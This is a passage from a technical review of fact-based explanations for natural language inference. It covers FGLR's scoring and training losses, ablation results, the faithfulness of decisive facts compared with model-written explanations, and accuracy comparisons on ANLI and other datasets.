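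Results with stronger and weaker classifiers partly fit the calculation. DeBERTa-large with standard training scored 68.1% on ANLI when applied to whole premises, 65.6% when applied to sentences and 62.2% when applied to facts, so its accuracy fell as the number of pieces rose. BERT-base showed no such pattern, scoring 48.1%, 49.2% and 48.0%. A weak classifier may gain enough from shorter inputs to make up for the extra chances of error.

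A false contradiction does more harm than a wrong neutral verdict because it always determines the label. A neutral verdict amounts to abstaining, and it changes the label only if the fact was decisive and no other fact on the list can replace it. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in fact-checking. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, they split 399 complex claims from breaking news on Twitter into 1,169 smaller ones and studied how errors on the small claims affected the verdict on the full claim. Cautious abstentions did significantly less damage than confident wrong answers. However, a language model reached the final verdict in their experiments and could discount a doubtful label, which the rules of atomic inference don't allow.

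A classifier for single facts therefore has to predict contradiction much less readily than a classifier for whole premises, and FGLR's training is designed to achieve this.

### How FGLR scores each fact

FGLR pairs each fact with the full hypothesis and passes the two texts through a pretrained language model, usually DeBERTa-base. The output is a list of numbers, rᵢ, that represents fact i together with the hypothesis. From rᵢ, FGLR computes a contradiction score and an entailment score, each between 0 and 1. The two calculations have the same form but separate trained parameters, so it is enough to give the one for contradiction:

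sᵢ = σ(W₂ · tanh(W₁rᵢ + b₁) + b₂)

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are parameters that FGLR learns in training. The tanh function maps numbers to between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid function, σ, maps the final result to between 0 and 1. FGLR classifies fact i as contradicting the hypothesis if sᵢ is above 0.5, and as entailing it if the entailment score is above 0.5. If both scores are above 0.5, contradiction takes precedence, and if neither is, the fact is neutral.

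FGLR needs only these scores to label a new pair. The rest of the design is for training, because ANLI has labels for pairs but none showing which individual fact makes a pair a contradiction.

To use the pair's label, FGLR combines the facts into a single prediction. It first divides each score by the sum of the scores, which gives weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

A separate layer computes another number for each fact, zᵢ, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. FGLR takes the weighted sum of the logits as its overall evidence for contradiction:

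z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

A fact with a high score therefore has more influence on z than a fact with a low one.

This design comes from *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018), which presents a way to find particular words in a sentence using only labels for whole sentences. One of its tasks was to detect uncertain statements in scientific writing and identify the words that express the uncertainty, such as "possible". Attention networks like this one usually compute their weights with an exponential function, which tends to single out one item. Rei and Søgaard replaced it with the sigmoid because a sentence may contain several relevant words or none. Similarly, a sentence pair may have several relevant facts or none, since a neutral pair should have no contradicting or entailing facts.

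Their results suggest that a network can learn to judge parts of a text when only the whole text is labelled, but how well depends on the task. In detecting words that express uncertainty, the network scored 73.3 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, while a network trained on labelled words scored 79.1. In detecting grammatical errors in language learners' essays, the scores were 28.3 and 34.8 respectively.

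### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. FGLR has two losses for contradiction and two for entailment. Each compares a prediction with a target y, which is 1 if the list should contain a fact of the relevant kind and 0 if it shouldn't.

The instance loss applies to the combined prediction for the whole pair:

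instance loss = (σ(W₃z + b₃) − y)²

The fact loss applies to the highest score on the list:

fact loss = (max(s₁, …, sₘ) − y)²

The rules depend on whether any fact passes the 0.5 threshold, so the highest score is the right one to train. If the target is 0, pushing the highest score below the threshold keeps every fact below it. If the target is 1, only one fact needs a high score.

This is also how FGLR deals with accumulating errors. An ordinary classifier is trained on each text separately, so a false contradiction on one fact in five adds little to its average loss. In FGLR, that one false contradiction determines the fact loss for the entire pair.

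The total loss adds everything up:

total loss = fact losses + λ × instance losses

Stacey and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1 and chose 0.9. Rei and Søgaard gave the losses on individual words a weight of only 0.01, against 1 for the loss on the whole sentence. The heavier weight makes sense for FGLR because its label is derived from the predictions for individual facts. FGLR also did slightly better when its language model started from the parameters of the ordinary NLI classifier instead of learning the task from scratch.

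### Targets for each label

The pair's label determines the targets.

| Label of the pair | Contradiction target | Entailment target |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1 | None: no training |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Entailment | 0 | 1 |

In their 2022 span-based system, Stacey and colleagues did not train the neutral score on contradictions because the right target was unknown. A hypothesis that contradicts the premise in one span may or may not also have a neutral span.

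That reason doesn't apply to premise facts. A premise that contradicts a hypothesis shouldn't contain a fact that entails the hypothesis, so the logical target would be 0. Stacey and colleagues tried this target, found that it slightly lowered accuracy, and left it out.

The paper doesn't explain the drop, but the order of the rules suggests a reason. FGLR uses the entailment score only after ruling out contradiction. For a contradiction pair, the entailment score can't affect whether the label is correct, because the label is right if the contradiction score passes the threshold and wrong otherwise, whether it is entailment or neutral. The entailment score therefore matters only for separating entailment from neutral.

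Training the entailment score to be 0 on contradictions is logically correct, but it could make the score worse at separating entailment from neutral. A squared loss encourages a score to match the probability that its target is 1. Suppose the chances for a difficult pair are 35% contradiction, 45% entailment and 20% neutral. The contradiction score would be about 0.35, which is too low to decide the label. The entailment score would be about 0.45, also too low, so the label would be neutral, the least likely of the three. Without contradictions in its training, the entailment score would be about 0.69 (45 divided by the remaining 65), and the label would be entailment. Real scores won't match the probabilities this closely.

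### A worked example

Suppose a pair has three facts with contradiction scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The scores add up to 1.2, so the weights are:

- Fact 1: 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75
- Fact 2: 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 0.17
- Fact 3: 0.1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.08

Suppose also that the logits are 2, −1 and −1. The weighted sum is 0.75 × 2 − 0.17 − 0.08 = 1.25. For simplicity, let W₃ be 1 and b₃ be 0. The sigmoid of 1.25 is about 0.78, so the combined prediction favours contradiction.

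The highest score is 0.9. The table shows the losses for contradiction under each target.

| | Target 1 (the pair is a contradiction) | Target 0 (it is neutral or an entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact loss | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Instance loss | (0.78 − 1)² ≈ 0.05 | (0.78 − 0)² ≈ 0.60 |

If the pair is a contradiction, both losses are small and training changes little. If it isn't, the fact loss is 81 times as large, and training sharply lowers the first fact's score. The fact loss doesn't directly affect the other two scores, because they aren't the highest. If the first score fell below 0.2, the second fact's score would become the highest and training would start to lower it.

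When the target is 1, the fact loss raises the score of whichever fact already scores highest, because it depends only on the highest score. If the first fact scores highest but the third is the one that contradicts the hypothesis, the loss still raises the first fact's score. Training can correct this only through other pairs, in which facts like the first appear without a contradiction. This may be why it helps to start from a classifier that can already recognise some contradictions.

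### Removing each loss

Stacey and colleagues measured each loss's contribution by removing one loss at a time. In the 2024 version, they report that removing the fact loss reduced accuracy on the three ANLI test sets combined from 60.7% to 39.5%. Without that loss, accuracy on R3 was 37.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

The worked example helps explain the collapse. Dividing all three scores by ten gives 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01, which sum to 0.12. The weights are still 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, so the combined prediction and the instance loss don't change. But the highest score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.09, so no fact passes the threshold and the rules no longer give a verdict of contradiction. Because the instance loss depends only on the relative sizes of the scores, training without the fact loss doesn't fix the absolute level that the rules depend on.

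The weights may also pick out the wrong facts. A high weight means a fact is useful for predicting the label, but it can be useful as evidence against contradiction. Rei and Søgaard saw something like this in a network trained to detect positive tweets. It gave a high weight to the word "disappointing", apparently because negative words are good evidence that a tweet isn't positive. In the same way, an entailing fact could get a high contradiction score under the instance loss alone. The fact loss prevents this by setting the highest contradiction score in an entailment pair to 0.

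Removing the instance loss instead lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 60.5%. Stacey and colleagues kept the loss for this small improvement, but a difference of 0.2 between two averages of ten runs could easily be chance, because FGLR's accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about half a point.

A developer could therefore build a much simpler system. Without the instance loss, the weights and logits have no purpose, so the system needs only a pair of scores for each fact and a loss on the highest score of each kind. This is a standard approach to multiple-instance learning, in which a group of items gets a positive label if at least one item in it is positive.

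### Language models as judges of single facts

A prompted language model could judge the facts without training, but GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 42.8% this way. It scored 45.0% on R1, the easiest round, where FGLR scored 71.8%, and 43.8% on R3, where FGLR scored 55.3%.

The model scored 59.4% on whole premises in a test that also let it write out its reasoning, so the gap isn't due to the facts alone. But some loss is expected because a model that judges each fact separately has several chances to produce a false contradiction.

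Later models are better at the task but still lose accuracy when they judge the parts of a hypothesis separately. *NLI under the Microscope* tested six models on 1,000 SNLI pairs. Each model first labelled the full pair, with 12 examples in its prompt. It then judged the parts of the hypothesis one at a time, and a program used fixed rules to derive the label from those judgements. The table shows the accuracy of each approach.

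| Model | Full pair | Label derived from parts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 81.3% | 8.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 81.9% | 6.6 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.7% | 84.8% | 2.9 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.2% | 82.9% | 2.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.2% | 78.9% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.1% | 74.9% | 7.2 points |

Every model was less accurate on single facts than on full pairs, and the model that was most accurate on full pairs lost the most accuracy. Accuracy on full pairs is therefore a poor guide to which model will judge single facts well.

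The experiment split the hypothesis and used the span system's rules, so errors accumulated differently, and one wrong verdict on any part was enough to miss an entailment. SNLI's premises are also short image captions, which are much easier than ANLI's passages. The results don't show how accurate a language model would be on premise facts, but they make it unlikely that GPT-3.5-turbo's trouble was unique to that model.

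All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer errors on each fact. How much this helps depends on which errors disappear, because with five facts per premise, even a 2% rate of false contradictions would mislabel about one neutral pair in ten if the errors were independent. A developer using a current model as the judge should measure that rate on facts, not on full pairs. If the model provides probabilities, the developer can also use pairs with known labels to raise the threshold for contradiction until the rate is acceptable. This is a crude substitute for the fact loss, which adjusts the verdicts directly.

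Disagreement between the two approaches is also a useful warning of error. For Llama-3-8B, the label for the full pair was inconsistent with the verdicts on the parts in about 19% of cases. The reported figures imply that the full-pair label was wrong in about 46% of those cases, compared with 15% of all cases. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures are 24% and about 12%. A system built on facts could label the whole premise separately and send a pair to a person when the two labels differ, although the label from the whole premise would have no explanation.

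### Where FGLR's gain comes from

If the fact loss works by suppressing false contradictions, FGLR's advantage over FactAI should come mainly from telling neutral pairs from contradictions. Stacey and colleagues tested this in the 2024 version by merging the two labels, so each system only had to choose between "entailment" and "not entailment". FactAI was then more accurate, at 73.7% against 72.3% for FGLR.

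Comparing these figures with the accuracy on three labels (54.9% for FactAI and 60.7% for FGLR) shows what share of the errors confused neutral with contradiction, because only those errors become correct when the two labels are merged. The table is based on the assumption that Stacey and colleagues merged the labels from those same runs.

| Share of all pairs | FactAI | FGLR |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral confused with contradiction | 18.8% | 11.6% |
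| Wrong about entailment | 26.3% | 27.7% |
| All errors | 45.1% | 39.3% |

FGLR confused neutral with contradiction 7.2 percentage points less often than FactAI did, but it was wrong about entailment 1.4 points more often, which leaves it 5.8 points ahead overall. This lead includes the effect of conditioned facts, which FactAI didn't receive.

The systems' verdicts on individual facts support the same conclusion. Stacey and colleagues annotated the facts for 100 validation pairs and compared the two systems without conditioned facts. When FGLR labeled a fact a contradiction, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for FactAI. FGLR found about the same share of the real contradictions (77% against 76%), so its training reduced false alarms without making it miss more contradictions.

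About two thirds of ANLI test pairs are neutral or contradictions, so a program that always answered "not entailment" would score about 67% on the merged labels. Both systems score only five to seven points higher.

The choice of system therefore depends partly on which labels the user needs. Many fact-checking tools check only whether a source supports a claim, and for that purpose the ordinary classifier in FactAI is at least as accurate as FGLR and needs no training on facts. FGLR's training is worthwhile when the user needs to know whether the source contradicts the claim or doesn't settle it. For example, a journalist has reason to correct an article if a source contradicts it, but needs to look for more evidence if the label is neutral.

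## What the decisive fact explains and what it does not

FactAI and FGLR use different classifiers, but their explanations come with the same guarantee that the label depends only on the classifier's predictions for a list of facts.

A fact is decisive if the classifier's verdict on it matches the label of the pair. In a contradiction, the classifier has judged that the fact contradicts the hypothesis, and in an entailment, that the fact entails it. The table shows what must happen when someone edits the list.

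| Original label | Label after removing every decisive fact | Label after keeping only the decisive facts |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment if a remaining fact entails the hypothesis, otherwise neutral | Contradiction |
| Entailment | Neutral | Entailment |
| Neutral | There is no decisive fact to remove | There is no decisive fact to keep |

These outcomes are certain because the classifier processes each fact separately, so removing one fact can't change its output for another. They wouldn't be certain with a model that processes the whole premise at once, since deleting one sentence may change how it processes the rest.

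Every decisive fact needs to be removed, not just one. The 2023 list for *The Magic Roundabout* has two facts that date the programme's creation to 1963, and both contradict the hypothesis that it was created in 1964. Deleting only one leaves the label unchanged, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the deleted fact had played no part.

For a neutral label, the explanation is that no fact on the list settles the hypothesis. A reader must read the whole list to confirm this, and still can't tell whether the premise leaves the hypothesis undecided or the generator omitted the relevant fact. The method therefore explains neutral labels least well, and about a third of ANLI's test pairs are neutral.

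The guarantee is also useful only if the facts are small and the verdicts are sensible, and the rules don't ensure either. A classifier that gave random verdicts would still satisfy the guarantee, because the label would follow from those verdicts. So would a generator that copied the entire premise into a single "fact". Deleting that fact would always remove the reason for the label, but the reader would not learn which part of the premise mattered.

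### What the guarantee leaves out

In the 2023 version, Stacey and colleagues claim that the third fact about Ernest Jones comes with "a guarantee that there was no other factor influencing the model's decision". This is true only of the last step. The generator influenced the decision by including the word "first", and the classifier also had to have learned that London is in Europe. In the 2024 version, they are more careful and acknowledge that the decision on each fact is not interpretable.

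Even with the guarantee, we can't tell which part of a fact mattered. One ANLI hypothesis calls the USS *Spence* a "Beltcher class" destroyer, whereas the premise calls it a Fletcher class destroyer. The conditioned fact gives the ship's class, its builder and the date construction began. If the classifier judges this fact a contradiction, the class name is probably the reason, but the verdict applies to the whole sentence and would look the same if the date had caused it.

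The guarantee also does not explain why the generator wrote the fact. This matters mainly for conditioned facts, which a system should label as conditioned when it shows explanations to users. The decisive fact may also misrepresent the premise, and only a separate check against the premise can rule that out.

### Deleting a fact and editing the premise

Someone who relies on a label may want to know whether a different premise would have changed it. They can't find out by deleting a fact from the list, because that doesn't rerun the generator.

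Suppose someone removes the year 1963 from the premise about *The Magic Roundabout* and has the generator produce a new list of facts. The new list may omit the year, as it should. But the generator may instead supply 1963 from its training data, as it may have done with the 192 episodes, and the label would then remain a contradiction without support from the premise. The generator may also reword a fact unrelated to the edit and so change how the classifier labels that fact.

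Editing the premise therefore tests the generator and the classifier together. The tester should also generate several lists of facts from the original premise to measure how often the label changes without an edit. If it changes for 5% of pairs, then a change in 5% of pairs after an edit is not evidence that the edits had an effect.

Deleting facts has an advantage over deleting words from a text, because the result of deleting words depends heavily on how it is done. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested explanations that rank the input words by importance. They kept the top 20% of the words, removed the others, and compared how well this preserved the model's prediction with how well keeping random words did.

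On *e-SNLI*, the words that one Llama model's attention weights ranked highest beat random words 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted all the other words. When they instead replaced the other words with words from other examples, the figure fell to 42.6%, which is worse than random. The two methods produce different kinds of strange text, and the strangeness affects the model's output as well as the missing information does. A fact list avoids this problem because the classifier processes each complete fact separately, so deleting one fact leaves no gap in the text of another.

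### The *Ottawa Sun* example

Decisive facts can be informative even when the label is right. In the *Ottawa Sun* pair, both systems correctly reject the claim that the purchase happened in the late nineties because it happened in 1988, but FactAI also cites the unrelated sale of 2015.

If someone deletes every statement of the 1988 purchase from the list, FGLR has no contradicting fact left and no longer predicts contradiction. This is correct, because nothing else on the list rules out a purchase in the late nineties. FactAI still predicts contradiction, now entirely because of the 2015 sale.

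FactAI's explanation is faithful in both cases, because the classifier did judge the 2015 sale a contradiction and that judgment was enough to produce the label. The explanation is not plausible, and that makes it useful because it reveals a mistake that would count as a success in an accuracy figure. A reader who notices the mistake can also predict others. For example, if the hypothesis correctly placed the purchase in the late eighties, FactAI might well label the pair a contradiction because of the same irrelevant sale.

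### How often people agree with the cited fact

The facts that Stacey and colleagues labelled by hand show how common such mistakes are. In the table, the 2024 figures exclude conditioned facts, and the 2023 figures are for FGLR built on DeBERTa-large and tested on R1. For each kind of verdict, precision is the share of the classifier's verdicts that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' verdicts that the classifier also gave.

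| System | Entailing facts: precision | Entailing facts: recall | Contradicting facts: precision | Contradicting facts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGLR, 2024 | 24% | 76% | 68% | 77% |
| FactAI, 2024 | 44% | 68% | 55% | 76% |
| FGLR with DeBERTa-large, 2023 | 43% | 86% | 66% | 64% |

In the 2024 sample, the annotators disagreed with FGLR on about three-quarters of the facts it marked as entailing the hypothesis. Dividing recall by precision shows that FGLR marked about three times as many entailing facts as the annotators did, and FactAI about one and a half times as many.

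The 2023 result is better, but FGLR still marked twice as many entailing facts as it should have. The result comes from a larger classifier and the easiest round of ANLI, so it doesn't show that the method got worse between the two versions.

FGLR can get a label right while citing a fact that doesn't justify it, so the low precision doesn't mean that three quarters of its entailment labels are wrong. In the 2023 results, 69% of the entailment labels on the R1 test set were correct, although only 43% of the entailing facts in the sample were. This mismatch arises easily when a hypothesis combines details from two facts. Neither fact entails the whole hypothesis, so the annotators mark neither, but FGLR may accept both as close enough and predict the right label.

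Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about partial support. Conditioned facts should reduce it, but the 2024 comparison didn't include them.

An "entailing" fact from FGLR is useful as the part of the premise to check first, but it is not proof. Both texts are short, so a reader can spot a gap, such as the missing "first" in the second Ernest Jones list, in a few seconds. "Contradicting" facts are more reliable, but about a third of them are also wrong.

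A developer could also use FGLR's classifier for contradiction and FactAI's for entailment. The 2024 precision figures suggest that readers would then see fewer unjustified facts of both kinds. But FactAI misses more of the facts that do entail the hypothesis, so some correct entailments would become neutral.

### When the hypothesis alone gives away the label

In the 2023 audit, Stacey and colleagues found that 4% of the pairs, or about five of the 119, could be labelled from the hypothesis alone. FGLR labelled all of them correctly. Its accuracy on R1 with DeBERTa-large was 75%, so it would label all of any five ordinary pairs correctly about a quarter of the time. The result therefore isn't evidence that FGLR is better at such pairs than at others.

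These pairs do raise a problem for the explanation. The classifier sees the full hypothesis each time it judges a fact, so anything in the hypothesis that leads it towards contradiction influences its judgment of every fact on the list. One or more facts will then pass the threshold, and the system will present them as the reason. Deleting them will change the label, as guaranteed, even though their content had little influence on the decision.

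FGLR's training may encourage the classifier to rely on the hypothesis's wording. When a training pair is a contradiction, the fact loss trains the classifier to give at least one fact a high contradiction score, even if the generator left out the fact that contradicts the hypothesis. The real reason is then missing from the list, but the classifier can still learn that hypotheses with certain wording tend to be contradictions.

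A tester can check whether the decisive fact explains a verdict of contradiction by replacing it with a fact from an unrelated premise and having the classifier judge that fact against the same hypothesis. For example, a fact about the Parma trolleybuses should be neutral towards a claim about a jeweller. If the classifier still predicts contradiction, the verdict depends mainly on the hypothesis, and the original fact explains very little. If the verdict changes to neutral, the content of the original fact mattered. The check needs no new facts from the generator, so a developer could run it on thousands of pairs.

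Even when a pair can be solved from the hypothesis alone, the premise may also contain a good reason for the label, and FGLR's classifier may have used it. The cited fact can't show whether the classifier relied on that reason or on the hypothesis alone.

### Explanations that a model writes for its own answer

An alternative is to ask a language model for a label and a sentence explaining it. The sentence is usually easier to read than a fact and can include the reasoning that connects the premise to the hypothesis, but it is not guaranteed to reflect how the model chose the label.

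In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested an early OpenAI model on 250 *e-SNLI* pairs. The model gave a label and then an explanation for each pair. Its labels were right 62% of the time, but all but three of its explanations (98.8%) supported the label it had given. Checking only whether the explanation matched the label would therefore have caught at most three of the 95 wrong labels.

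Checking the explanation against the source was much more informative. Ye and Durrett measured this on question answering rather than on *e-SNLI*, where many explanations depend on general knowledge. In one set of artificial questions, the same model answered 54.8% correctly when it explained its answers after giving them. In 89.6% of cases, whether the explanation was true to the text matched whether the answer was right. This is encouraging for generated facts, because a premise fact is easy to check against its source in the same way.

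### Tests that change the input

A year later, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether such explanations were faithful. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, they inserted words into *e-SNLI* pairs until the model changed its label, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted words. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the label from neutral to contradiction, but the explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it did not mention the colour.

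The researchers applied this test to four systems built on T5, a language model that they had trained on human explanations. They found insertions that changed the label for 61 to 67% of the test pairs, and about half of the resulting explanations left out the inserted words, so the test exposed failures in 31 to 37% of all pairs. These figures don't estimate the overall rate of unfaithful explanations, because the test covers only one kind of failure and depends on finding the right words to insert.

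Their other test built a new premise and hypothesis from the explanation. If the stated reason was the real one, the model should have given the new pair the same label as the original. They could build a new pair for only 39 to 45% of the original pairs, and the label changed in roughly a fifth of those.

Atanasova and colleagues also compared systems that write an explanation before choosing the label with systems that write one for a given label. Camburu and colleagues had hoped in 2018 that explaining first would make the explanation more trustworthy. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent advantage, and the systems that explained first did slightly worse in most cases.

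The same test could be applied to the whole fact pipeline, but the words would have to be inserted into the premise. A premise fact such as "The man's suit is black" is a good reason for rejecting a blue suit, but a test that inserted "blue" into the hypothesis would wrongly count the fact as unfaithful because it doesn't contain that word.

### Newer models on the same test

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) ran insertion tests on 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful, but even the largest sometimes failed. In one *e-SNLI* pair, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the probability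 of entailment rose to 93.8%. The model's explanation was that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors, and it didn't mention "greyish".

Siegel and colleagues also point out that a model could pass the original test by repeating the entire input as its explanation, since this would always include the inserted word. They therefore measure whether explanations mention inserted words more often when those words changed the label. Decisive facts that contain much of the premise have a similar weakness. They are more likely to include the real reason, but they tell the reader less.

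A model can improve its explanations with help. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) had four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters revise their explanations up to three times without changing their answers. In the best variant, each model received the five input words that its own attention weights ranked as most important. Averaged over *e-SNLI* and two other datasets, the share of explanations that omitted a decisive inserted word fell from 54.81% to 36.02%.

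Part of this gain may come from how the test works. An explanation counts as faithful if it contains the inserted word, and the feedback often gives the model that word to include. Even with this help, more than a third of the explanations failed the test.

Size makes a larger difference. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) covers a different kind of explanation, in which a model rewrites the input in a way that should change its own answer. The explanation is faithful if the answer does change. Faithfulness rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The gains must eventually slow, because a model that started at 50% would otherwise pass 100% after five doublings, but they suggest that results from small models understate what the largest current models can do.

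### Evidence that a model quotes from the input

The closest comparison with decisive facts is in *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026). Two language models labeled *e-SNLI* pairs and copied out the words that served as evidence. They then labeled the pairs again with those words hidden, and separately with only those words visible. The table shows the English results.

| Model | Label changed when the evidence was hidden | Label stayed the same when only the evidence was visible |
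|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 38% |

In at least a third of cases, then, the models gave the same label without the evidence they had cited. In most cases, the evidence alone wasn't enough to reproduce the label. If the tester removed facts from FGLR's list instead, a contradiction or entailment label would always change without the decisive facts and always stay the same with only those facts.

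However, this comparison is biased toward FGLR, because Banerjee and colleagues changed the input to the whole system, whereas deleting a fact changes only the input to the last two steps. An equivalent test would hide the part of the premise that a decisive fact came from and have the generator write a new list. Stacey and colleagues don't report such a test, but FGLR would almost certainly score below 100% on it. The language models' scores also partly reflect their reaction to hidden words, the problem that Basu and Chakraborty identified.

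A model's cited evidence can be only loosely tied to its decision. For pairs translated into Hindi, Banerjee and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to cite evidence in Hindi but write its explanation in either Hindi or English. The language of the explanation barely affected accuracy, but hiding the evidence changed the label in 72% of cases when the explanation was in Hindi and in only 46% when it was in English. In FGLR, the verdicts exist before the system presents its explanation, so the presentation can't affect which facts are decisive. A developer could translate the decisive fact into another language without weakening its link to the label.

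### Whether a convincing explanation is more likely to be faithful

Readers can judge whether an explanation sounds plausible, but the evidence is mixed on whether plausibility is a sign of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on *e-SNLI*, with GPT-4o as the judge of plausibility, but warns that the sample was small. Basu and Chakraborty measured plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlighted with those that people had chosen, and found no detectable correlation in three models, with about 400 pairs for each.

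These results don't necessarily conflict. The 2024 study compared models, and larger models tended to do better on both measures. Basu and Chakraborty compared explanations from the same model. A better model may therefore give explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, but a reader can't infer how faithful a single explanation is from how convincing it is. The two studies also covered different kinds of explanation, written sentences in one and highlighted words in the other.

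Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked explanations by two recent measures of faithfulness and found that the measures often favoured different explanations. The guarantee for a fact list doesn't depend on the choice of measure, but any claim about the whole pipeline would.

### Explanations for a label chosen in advance

A language model can also explain a label it didn't choose. When a model got an example wrong, Dhaini and colleagues gave it the correct label, had it explain that label, and used the explanation as a worked example in later prompts. On average, these explanations were more useful than explanations of the model's original wrong answers. They can't have been faithful to the original decision, since they justify a different label.

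Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, show how readily models justify conflicting labels for the same pair. They gave four Llama and Qwen models 500 NLI pairs and asked for explanations of each possible label. The models could decline if a label had no reasonable justification. Three of them justified all three labels for essentially every pair, and the fourth averaged 2.87 labels per pair. Human experts had explained an average of 1.76. Some pairs have more than one defensible label, but very few can have three.

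The models then scored how well each of their explanations supported its label. The average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 out of 1 when the models scored each explanation alone, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when they scored it alongside their other explanations for the same pair.

FGLR is less vulnerable to this because it is not given a label to justify, and a separate classifier determines which facts are decisive. The conditioned fact is the weak point because the generator must write one for every pair.

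The drop in scores also suggests that when a list contains both a contradicting fact and an entailing one, a system should show the two together and flag them for review. Something has probably gone wrong in such a list, but a reader who sees only the contradicting fact won't notice.

### Whether the facts help people

Neither version of the work by Stacey and colleagues includes a user study, so the work provides no evidence on whether decisive facts help people predict what a system will do or catch its mistakes. The studies of free-text explanations described here did not test this for facts either.

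The closest study is *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 people rated *e-SNLI* explanations for trustworthiness and coherence. Explanations from compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory, scored up to 8.5% lower than those from the full models. A language model's ratings of the same explanations didn't reliably match the human ratings. But the participants only rated how much they trusted each explanation, and nobody checked whether that trust was justified.

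A useful experiment would show participants the premise, the hypothesis and the system's label, and ask whether they accept the label. One group would also see the decisive fact, another would see a free-text explanation, and a third would see neither. Researchers would count how many wrong labels each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected. The results for entailment would be especially informative, because most of the entailing facts that FGLR cites don't fully support the hypothesis. Careful readers might notice this and catch errors, while hurried ones might accept the label because the fact is relevant.

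The experiment could also measure how well participants predict FactAI's labels. They would see its two decisive facts for the *Ottawa Sun* and guess its label for a new hypothesis that gives the correct date. Anyone who understood the explanation should expect FactAI to get the label wrong.

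## Accuracy, cost and the alternatives to generated facts

An explanation is of little use if the label it comes with is usually wrong, so a developer needs to know how accurate a fact-based system is and whether a simpler one would do as well. For the 2024 version of their work, Stacey and colleagues compared systems that apply their classifiers to the whole premise, spans of the hypothesis, sentences of the premise, or generated facts. They trained each system on ANLI, then tested it on ANLI and three other datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

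| Model and system | R3 of ANLI | All of ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base, ordinary classifier | 51.7 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 85.0 | 59.6 |
| DeBERTa-base, hypothesis spans | 47.1 | 53.0 | 48.9 | 82.3 | 56.3 |
| DeBERTa-base, sentences (SenLR) | 52.3 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 83.7 | 53.8 |
| DeBERTa-base, facts (FGLR) | 55.3 | 60.7 | 49.1 | 80.8 | 70.7 |
| DeBERTa-large, ordinary classifier | 61.7 | 68.1 | 56.0 | 90.4 | 68.9 |
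| DeBERTa-large, hypothesis spans | 58.3 | 64.1 | 54.7 | 87.5 | 65.8 |
| DeBERTa-large, sentences (SenLR) | 62.0 | 67.5 | 56.3 | 86.3 | 64.5 |
| DeBERTa-large, facts (FGLR) | 63.1 | 67.7 | 52.7 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

SenLR has the same design as FGLR but uses the premise's own sentences, so it needs no generator. The span system, from 2022, splits the hypothesis.

With DeBERTa-base, FGLR is the most accurate system on ANLI, 2.2 points ahead of the ordinary classifier. With DeBERTa-large, the ordinary classifier, FGLR and SenLR are within 0.6 points of each other. FGLR's lead over SenLR there is about six of the 3,200 test pairs, which is well within the variation between training runs.

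FGLR compares best with the other systems on R3, the hardest round. With DeBERTa-large, it is 2.1 points behind the ordinary classifier on R1 but 1.4 points ahead on R3. In the 2023 version, its R3 score of 62.2% was the highest published at the time. Some of this advantage comes from the conditioned facts, which SenLR didn't receive.

Training the classifier on individual facts seems to help more than training it on individual sentences. With DeBERTa-large, FGLR is 5.5 points ahead of FactAI, partly because of the conditioned facts, while SenLR is only 1.9 points ahead of SenAI, which judges sentences with the ordinary classifier. Without this training, sentences score 3.4 points higher than facts, so sentences are the better choice for a developer who can't train a classifier.

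On ANLI, the span system is the least accurate of the four in the table, scoring four to six points below the ordinary classifier. Its accuracy with DeBERTa-base is much lower in the 2023 version, at 41.4%, so the later figure of 53.0% is fairer to cite.

### Datasets outside the training data

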